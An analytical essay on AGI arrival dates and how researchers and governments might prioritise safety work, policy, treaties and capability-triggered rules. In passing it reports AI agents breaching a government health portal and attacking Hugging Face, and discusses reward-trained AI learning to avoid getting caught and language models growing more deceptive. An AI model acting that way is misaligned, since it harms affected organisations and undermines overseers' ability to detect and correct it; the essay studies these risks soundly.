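If AGI arrives late, there are two reasons to expect slower progress afterward. Better software takes effect sooner than better chip designs, which take effect sooner than new chip factories, so AI will probably speed up software first. And if each improvement is hard to make, AI research will take longer to automate and will move more slowly once automated. Slower progress gives institutions more warning.

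Work on AI can then do good in two ways. It can make a takeover less likely, or it can improve the future that people get if they avoid one, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI. Forethought measures each as a product:

- Preventing takeover: reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- Improving the future: increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

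A researcher who can reduce the risk of AI takeover by the same amount at either of two dates should prefer the date at which avoiding takeover would lead to a better future.

### What would a future without takeover be worth?

The note's appendix assumes that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, both estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles on the way to such a future. Each estimate assumes that people have avoided takeover and cleared the hurdles listed above it. Mia's figure comes first in each cell, and the percentages are rounded.

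| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They think and bargain well enough to act on those values | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
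| Value of the future, where 1 is the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia's values are three to five times as high as Will's, but leverage depends on the ratio between the values for different dates, and the two roughly agree on those ratios. Forethought concludes that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it is automated by 2045. The 90% seems to be a mistake, because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which would lower the top of that range to about 75%.

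Only the first row includes much of the calculation behind it. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over every other country in the 2027 scenario, and puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if that happens. An American lead has an 85% chance and carries a 22% risk of a coup. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. By 2045 the risk of an American coup falls to 7%, but the chance of a Chinese lead rises to 50%, which outweighs the improvement. The authors had expected later dates to look better, and the possibility of a Chinese lead was the main reason they changed their minds.

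Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the third and fourth rows, which together raise the value of the future by about 25% in Mia's figures and 47% in Will's. Mia calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the fourth. Both accept that they could have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day. The ranking of dates is therefore very weak evidence, though the reason for multiplying by the value of the future still holds.

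The exercise also depends on a contestable view of what matters. Someone who cares mainly about whether people survive would value all futures without a takeover or another catastrophe about equally. The last two rows would then no longer matter, and leverage would depend almost entirely on how much a person can reduce the risk at each date.

### One percentage point or one and a half

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated by 2035. If that future is worth 50% more than the one in the 2027 scenario, the researcher would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points there to do more good. With Mia's lower estimate, the threshold would be 1.3 points.

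Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly pass this test, since they can start at once and few others will be ready. For funders, it leans towards dates closer to 2035. Money is hard to spend well in a year or two because new organisations have to hire and train people first. The effective altruism movement, a major source of people and money for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for the nine years to 2035, its resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large. By then, funders might also be able to pay for AI systems that do research, which they could copy as often as they liked. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more too, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

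These comparisons still leave out probability. Take someone with a long timeline who divides their credence among the three scenarios as 10%, 30% and 60%, and who could cut takeover risk by 3 points, 1.5 points and 1 point respectively. With Mia's values, and 0.16 for 2045, the priorities are:

- 2027: 0.10 × 3 × 0.21 = 0.06
- 2035: 0.30 × 1.5 × 0.27 = 0.12
- 2045: 0.60 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.10

Even this person would have reason to prioritize 2027, the date they consider most likely, only if they could cut the risk in that scenario by about 6 percentage points. As of December 2026, they would have little more than a year to do so.

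Two people with identical timelines can also have good reason to prepare for different AGI arrival dates if they disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose a given effort always multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by the same factor. If the chance of avoiding it is p, the effort changes that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For an optimist who puts p at 70% for early AGI and 95% for late AGI, the effort achieves over four times as much if AGI comes early. For a pessimist who puts p at 1% for early AGI and 20% for late AGI, it achieves about sixteen times as much if AGI comes late.

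The case for focusing on late AGI is clearer for work on improving the future. Forethought thinks people are more likely to avoid takeover if AGI comes later, and this work is useful only if they do. Forethought is unsure whether the work would also get easier. Researchers would understand the problems better, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to influence a government project, especially a Chinese one. Forethought tentatively advises people doing this work to focus on AGI arriving around 2045.

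### Ord's case for slow projects

Toby Ord worries that safety researchers have gone beyond guarding against early AGI and are planning as if it will arrive early. In his essay for Forethought, he lists work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department.

A book needs about five years to have an effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his July 2026 interview, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. Even then, a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative still does five times as much. A project that loses 20% of its value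 breaks even if it would otherwise be 1.25 times as good as the alternative, and one that loses half breaks even if it would otherwise be twice as good.

The loss is smaller still for someone who thinks breakthroughs are missing. If AGI needs three and they arrive once a decade on average, the chance that it comes within five years is about 1.4%. If there is instead a 30% chance that no breakthrough is needed, and in that case AGI has even odds of arriving in each decade, the overall chance rises to about 10%. On either assumption, the risk of being too late is a poor reason to give up a promising five-year project.

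Ord draws his examples from his own career. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

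These examples are all successes, and most people who found a movement or write a book achieve much less. For the calculation to hold, the tenfold advantage has to be an average that includes the failures. The calculation also counts a book that appears a month before AGI as in time. Work that prepares for early AGI has another advantage, because so few people are doing it. If that made an hour of such work three times as valuable, a project with a 20% chance of finishing too late would have to be nearly four times as good to compete.

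Ord acknowledges this last point, and says that the advantage of neglected work is sometimes larger than the loss from being late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that AGI comes early. He also says that people often avoid slow projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AGI makes the work obsolete, but that a decision can be right even if it turns out badly.

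### Does work for early dates carry over?

Critics of Ord's advice reply that research aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at late AGI is often worthless if it comes early. A team that learns to catch today's models cheating will still have its tools and experience in 2035, but a plan to place sympathetic officials in senior posts by 2040 achieves little if AGI arrives in 2028. Problems that already exist are also easier to think about clearly. On this view, people should prepare for early AGI now and turn to other work later if AGI has not yet arrived.

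The reply is strong for most research but weak for work with a long lead time. It takes twenty years for an official to gain twenty years' experience, so waiting until AGI has failed to arrive early would use up the time that a late date provides. Planning for an early date can also do harm if AGI comes late. A company that thinks AGI is imminent may race to build a safe version before a less careful rival builds one, and so speed up the whole field. Ord warns that safety advocates could also lose influence if they stake their credibility on a date that passes without AGI.

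Some kinds of work suit particular dates much better than others:

| Work | Dates it suits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improving policy inside today's leading AI companies | The next few years | Other companies or governments may lead later |
| Detailed safety plans using existing techniques | The next few years | Better techniques will replace them |
| American national policy | Almost any | The United States is likely to matter throughout |
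| Building a safety field in China | 2035 and later | It takes a long time, and China is more likely to lead |
| Policy in middle-sized powers | 2035 and later | They need time to gain influence over AI |
| Recruiting students, or backing candidates for junior office | 2035 and later | They need years to reach influential positions |

Ord would rather have different people specialize in different dates than have each person divide their time among all of them. He would have people who can help at an AI company now stay there, and people with a rare chance to build an institution take it. A student and a senior engineer could therefore reasonably choose different work even if they agreed about when AGI will arrive.

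### If AGI has a different design

Ng and LeCun object to early safety work on the grounds that AGI may have an unfamiliar design. This objection applies mainly to technical research, most of which is now on language models.

How much safety work would be lost depends on how closely AGI resembles today's models. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI designs to a family tree. Language models split off with the transformer in 2017, but they share deep learning and neural networks with many other systems. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He notes that even Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from language models.

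Different kinds of safety research depend on different parts of this inheritance:

| Research | What it requires of AGI | Likely carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: reading a model's written reasoning | It thinks in human language | Poor |
| Alignment training: using human ratings to make a model helpful and honest | It already has good behaviour to select from | Disputed |
| Interpretability: examining a network's internal activity | It is a neural network | Good for methods, poor for findings about particular models |
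| Evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | It stays much the same after the test | Good for the tests, poorer for the conclusions |
| Theory: how goals and incentives go wrong | Very little | Good |
| Institutions and trained people | Almost nothing | Good, apart from rules written for present hardware |

The clearest loss would be readable reasoning. Ord calls it an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, because researchers can often see what a model is planning by reading its written reasoning. A system that reasoned in some other form would remove this advantage, and so could a change that made today's models slightly more efficient. He thinks research that makes AI more capable at the expense of readable reasoning could be among the most harmful ever done.

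### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed case that current methods won't carry over. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent, and that the human cortex runs a simpler and more powerful learning algorithm that somebody will eventually work out or reinvent. According to *My AGI safety research* (2025), preparing for that has been his main concern since 2019. He guesses it is 5 to 25 years away.

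Byrnes expects very little warning, because he thinks the new kind of AI will look like a minor research topic until shortly before it overtakes people. He thinks getting from one stage to the other will take at most about 30 person-years of work, spread over no more than two years. Training it might need only the graphics chip from one gaming computer. If so, safety researchers have to do their work while the new design still looks unimportant. He therefore thinks that whether AGI is five years away or 25 makes little difference to present decisions.

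His argument about alignment training is in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A language model first learns to predict human text, and its predictions are also its behaviour. If people usually answer a polite question politely, so does the model. Training on human ratings then makes some of these ready-made behaviours more common. Byrnes illustrates this with rough, partly invented figures for the chance that a model produces a particular difficult proof:

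- Before any training: 10⁻⁵⁰
- After learning to predict text: 0.1%
- After training on human ratings: 1%
- After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers: 30%

Predicting text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards by 300. If these figures are even roughly right, most of what a language model does comes from imitating people, which is why it tends to seem decent.

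A brain-like system would learn by reward and wouldn't copy people automatically. If it saw a man queue and get an ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but not that it ought to queue. Similarly, it could learn everything about human kindness without wanting to be kind. Its wants would come from the reward its programmers wrote, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write. If they rewarded behaviour that human judges approved of, a capable system might learn to avoid getting caught misbehaving.

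Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in comments on both essays. He thinks interpretability and training on human ratings would transfer to a brain-like system, because both kinds of AI learn from data in broadly similar ways. He also thinks developers could make such a system imitate people much more than a brain does, since that would make it useful sooner. He expects weaker versions to come first, running in large data centres, which would give researchers something to study. Chess and Go programs, for example, took many years to pass from amateur to champion level.

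Training on human ratings has already worked across one change of this kind. Researchers showed in 2017 that it could train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and only later used it on chatbots. But those early systems were far too weak to deceive their judges, so the precedent doesn't answer Byrnes's main worry. Greenblatt's point about imitation is stronger. Developers would have a commercial reason to keep using human text, which would preserve at least some of today's advantage.

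Byrnes is more convincing about systems that never stop learning. A test shows what an AI can do on the day, but an AI that keeps learning might fail a hacking test in May and work out the method in July. Its goals might change as well. Checking a small sample of its decisions would be hard, because after six months of running a company, for example, it would base each decision on knowledge the checker lacked. A language model that learned on the job would raise the same problems as a brain-like AI, so research on them is useful under either paradigm.

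His low opinion of language models as research assistants now looks wrong. In 2025 he considered them basically trustworthy but not competent enough to make a huge difference to safety research, and classed them with ordinary programming tools. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might resist even enormous investment, but Claude helped to prove it the following year. If today's models are as trustworthy as he thought, they may now be able to help prepare for the next paradigm. However, the attack on Hugging Face casts serious doubt on their trustworthiness, and computers can't check ideas about alignment the way they check proofs.

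### Is the present design unusually safe?

Forethought suggests, in line with Byrnes's argument, that AGI might be safer in one respect if it came soon, because it would probably have the same design as today's systems. Those systems learn from human text, so they have a good understanding of human values before anyone trains them to behave, unlike an AI that had learned only to win strategy games such as *StarCraft*. Forethought still thinks the overall risk of takeover is lower if AGI comes later, because the world will have had more time to prepare and progress will be slower.

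The breakthrough premise weakens the second of those reasons. Progress has to be a long series of similar steps for its slowness to suggest that every improvement is hard. If researchers instead spend twenty years missing one idea, progress could be very fast once they have it, because the chips and the money will already be there. Alexander similarly argues that large companies could train a promising new design at full scale almost at once. If AGI arrived late, there would then be more years to prepare for it, but the transition would not be slower.

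This matters most for work on improving the future, which helps only if there is no takeover. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 80% with today's design and 20% with a brain-like one, the same improvement would have a quarter of the expected value in the brain-like case. People who expect AGI to come late through gradual progress have good reason to take Forethought's advice and work on the quality of the future, while those who expect a late but sudden breakthrough have more reason to work on preventing takeover.

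Byrnes also thinks the present advantage is shrinking. Companies are using more reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the model achieves it. He expects language models to become more deceptive as imitation matters less. If he is right, research on reward-driven systems will be needed even if language models lead to AGI.

### Matching the research to the date

The date and the design of AGI are linked, and that makes choosing easier. Consider again the forecaster who is 70% sure that three breakthroughs are missing. If AGI needs no breakthrough, we can assume that it would have roughly today's design. The chance of that design then depends heavily on when AGI arrives:

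| If AGI arrives | Chance that it has roughly today's design |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 73% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 31% |
| After 20 years | 14% |

Even someone who thinks AGI requires missing breakthroughs should expect it to look much like current models if it arrives early. Research tied to those models is therefore sensible preparation for the next ten years, but it would be of little help in preparing for the 2040s. Interpretability researchers who expect a long wait could favour methods that work on any neural network over detailed studies of one model. People who design evaluations could start testing systems that keep learning.

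Research on unfamiliar AI designs gains most if AGI is far off, but it can begin now. Byrnes studies how the brain's reward system makes most people care about each other, hoping to build something similar into AI. He is less pessimistic than some of his colleagues because programmers would choose the AI's reward directly, and because he thinks the part of the human genome that produces compassion may be equivalent to only dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Much of this work may go unused if language models reach AGI first. But very few people are doing it, and if Byrnes is right about how little warning there will be, nobody will have time to start it once the new design begins to work.

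## What should governments do if AGI may be decades away?

Researchers can each focus on a different arrival date for AGI, but a government's laws apply to everyone, including people who disagree about the date. A government that prepares only for an early date may burden an industry for decades with rules against a danger that hasn't come, while one that prepares only for a late date may have nothing ready if AGI arrives early. Some policies are easier to choose because their value depends much less on the date.

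### Sorting policies by date

| Policy | When it pays off most | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Any date | AI agents already do damage |
| Outside testing | Any date | Testers' skills carry over to new designs |
| Technical staff in government | Any date | Most other policies need them |
| Emergency powers over training runs | AGI is near | A few companies may be close to a dangerous system |
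| Treaties | AGI is far off | Negotiations take years |
| Education | AGI is far off | Pupils take years to reach the workforce |
| Broad research funding | AGI is far off | Results take years to mature |

The case for incident reporting doesn't depend on AGI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age. Existing reporting duties may miss such cases. The legal research institute LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that even the European Union's reporting duty has important gaps. It wants regulators to interpret that duty according to its purpose, so that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are reported.

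Outside testing and technical staff are investments in institutions. In their April 2026 survey of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues think such investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different paradigm. Particular tests go out of date, but staff who can write new ones and a right of access to unreleased models remain useful.

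However, a law that requires testing achieves little if the government lacks the staff to do it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposal to make a US government agency test leading models before release. Under the proposal, the agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

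Emergency powers over training runs are most useful when a few identifiable companies are close to building something dangerous. If AGI is decades away, officials will seldom have a good reason to use these powers, and they may use them badly. But a government can pass the law long before it needs the power. An unused power is much less of a burden than an active one, though companies and investors still have to allow for the chance that officials will use it.

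Treaties can take longer than any of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 after more than a decade of negotiation, and an AI treaty that took as long would take effect in the late 2030s. Education reform is similarly slow. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in about 2039, so a new curriculum will help most if there are still jobs for school leavers then.

Sarma and colleagues would fund research continuously, whatever anyone believes about when AGI will arrive, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. This is compatible with counting research among the policies whose benefits come late. Most of its benefit may depend on AGI arriving late, but a government that thinks this fairly likely should still fund it.

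Help for workers who lose their jobs doesn't fit neatly into the table. A government can wait for measurable job losses before it spends more on this help, but it needs years to set up the insurance and retraining schemes that provide it.

### Seven years from proposal to duty

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, shows how slow legislation can be:

- **April 2021:** the European Commission proposes the law.
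- **August 2024:** the law comes into force.
- **December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies will face these duties about seven years after the Commission proposed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

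A similar law proposed today would take full effect in 2033 or 2034. That is before Toby Ord's median forecast of 2038 but after Daniel Kokotajlo's of 2030. Even a forecaster who is 70% sure that three breakthroughs are missing should give AGI about a 14% chance of arriving within seven years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison fits the EU's AI Act. But slowness justifies starting early only on laws that will still make sense when they take effect, and the Commission wrote its first draft of the Act before most people had used a capable chatbot.

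### The case for restraint

The best-known case for restraint is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their argument doesn't depend on a missing breakthrough, because they expect the delay to come from how slowly people and organisations change.

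Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that society can withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that patches its software and keeps working backups is harder to hold to ransom, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. A government that expects uncontrollable superintelligence might instead restrict who can build or release powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly because the restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one company's failure would affect everyone.

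Sarma and colleagues add that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn that someone who points to a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution.

AI that is "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense still leaves governments with plenty to do. In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but wanted the government to restrict what companies can release. In it they describe ways to build resilience without extraordinary powers and ask why governments have neglected them. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI "transformative" and asking for serious reform of institutions. They also want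 better evidence on whether AI can improve itself. According to a legal review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restraint doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

Resilience is a good policy whenever AGI arrives, but slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack didn't depend on customers adopting them. Better security would probably have stopped that attack, but it might not stop much more capable agents. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that people could keep advanced AI under control without also giving it the right goals. If the paper is right, resilience may not be enough even if AGI is decades away.

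### The case for haste

Amodei's case for acting quickly doesn't include a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wants the leading companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes legislation with five parts, which Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe in more detail:

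- Companies assess the risks of their leading models from the start of training or internal use.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, much as examiners do in banks.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- A regulator holds back models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

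Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

If a company trains a major new model every six months, the 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real delay would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. How much smaller depends on the fourth premise of the case for long timelines. A company loses little by waiting if people still set the pace of research, but a lot if AI does most of the research, which is also when slowing down matters most. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can therefore support this rule without much fear of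 being wrong.

A government power to block training is harder to accept for people who expect AGI to take decades, because officials can wrongly stop a useful model however far off AGI is. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits on AI's abilities, but Parekh notes that they propose no role for government and no way to enforce the limits.

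David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can afford and small companies can't. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company earning $65 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

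Exempting small developers would remove most of that problem. Sacks himself said in October that some ideas in a bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). An exemption also has a drawback, because people can download small models and strip out their safeguards. Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, but so does any company that would rather avoid them. Governments should consider the danger of capture when deciding which developers the rules should cover, but it is a poor reason to leave the largest ones unregulated.

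Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Liability works no matter when AGI arrives, because it makes companies pay for the harm their products do. But it applies only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems right.

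### When a policy meets the wrong date

US controls on advanced chip exports to China may help if AGI comes soon but do harm if it comes late. They deny Chinese companies chips now but also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to develop that industry. He says the White House considered this problem when it drafted the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind.

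A simple calculation shows how the effect could reverse. Suppose the controls cut China's computing power to a fifth of what it would have been, but raise its growth from 40% to 70% a year:

| Years after the controls begin | China's computing power, compared with no controls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 6 (2028) | 64% |
| 8 (2030) | 95% |
| 13 (2035) | 250% |

With these invented numbers, the controls would help the United States if AGI arrived before about 2031 and hurt it if AGI arrived later. The real effect on growth may be much smaller, because China had made chips a national priority years before the controls. Amodei still wants the United States to keep them in place, which fits his expectation that AGI is near. A government that is less sure when AGI will arrive should at least estimate when the advantage would end. Lifting the controls at that point wouldn't undo their effect, since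 China would keep the factories it had built.

Widely publicised dates can also damage the policies they support. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

A law justified by a forecast can lose support when the predicted date passes, even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The November forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues gives roughly an even chance that 2028 will begin without AI that could automate all white-collar work. If a minister had justified an incident-reporting law by saying that such AI would arrive in 2027, opponents could then call for the law's repeal, though it would be as useful as before. Justifying the law by the harm that AI agents already do would be safer.

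### Rules triggered by measured capability

A government can avoid having to predict when AGI will arrive by writing rules that take effect when AI passes a measured threshold. For example, a company might have to meet stricter security standards once its model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If AGI is forty years away, some of the strictest rules may not apply for decades and will impose little burden until then, but if it is three years away, they will apply almost at once. People who disagree about the date could therefore support the same law.

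The threshold should measure capability rather than computing power. The bill that Sacks criticised would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. He complained that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, since computing power keeps getting cheaper. It would also miss a growing number of dangerous models. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years. And if Steven Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a brain-like design, someone might train it on a gaming computer. According to Parekh, Amodei had suggested limits on computing power in September but now prefers capability thresholds. Capability thresholds also give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, since a model with good enough safeguards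 can go ahead.

But capability is harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra would have passed an 80% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard one. Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which the best models were still well below expert level, but by November models had scored above 90% on both. The most useful measure for this purpose may be how much of AI research is automated, but only the companies can track it closely, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose it. A reporting duty would help here too.

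A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours, and that the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. If officials need six months to respond, the trigger has to be set at about 57 hours. If they must first pass a new law, and that takes 40 months, as the AI Act did, they need 46 months in all, and the trigger has to be set at about three minutes. In practice, a trigger is useful only if the law, the money and the staff are already in place.

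This calculation assumes steady progress, which scaling tends to produce. A sceptic who thinks AGI depends on an unpredictable idea has less reason to trust a trigger, because a new design might pass the threshold and become dangerous at almost the same time. Byrnes expects very little warning. Such a sceptic should want testers to examine unfamiliar designs as well as the largest companies' products, and should rely more on preparations that need no trigger.

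Sarma and colleagues are also wary of automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy much. When a milestone arrives, people disagree about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would rather use triggers to make officials reconsider their plans. For example, they think anyone planning for AGI to arrive late should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. This approach is sensible for most policies. But officials may have only months to respond to the most dangerous abilities, so for those an automatic rule that they can later relax seems safer than a commitment to reconsider.

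### What a forecast can tell a minister

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence behind forecasts by how consistent and independent it is:

| Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| The general movement towards earlier forecasts | High |
| Whether scaling will keep improving models | Medium |
| Particular dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

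The items rated high are mostly about resources and opinion. They give a minister good grounds for expecting more powerful AI, but they don't settle whether a breakthrough is missing.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how particular policies would change the outcome, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a proposed law would lower that chance to 10%.

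Language models drafted most of the survey under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. The survey still contains at least one mistake, because it repeats a finding by Armstrong and Sotala about experts and laypeople that came from a spreadsheet error. The advice on planning doesn't depend on that finding.

Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient when experts disagree. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts consider that possible too. A minister who dislikes regulation might pick Ege Erdil's median of 2045, and one who wants emergency powers might pick Kokotajlo's of 2030.

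The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but a crude response. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a California safety bill that members of Congress opposed, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Evidence should guide policy, but for some harms the first clear evidence would be the harm itself. So a lack of evidence is a good reason to fund testing and require reporting, since both produce the evidence that the bill's opponents wanted.

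*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their capacity to deal with AI while its effects are still uncertain. Its only assumption about dates is that AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did is a real possibility within ten years. Most people with long timelines can accept that. Even the forecaster who is 70% sure that three breakthroughs are missing gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, the same odds as the mayor's volcano.
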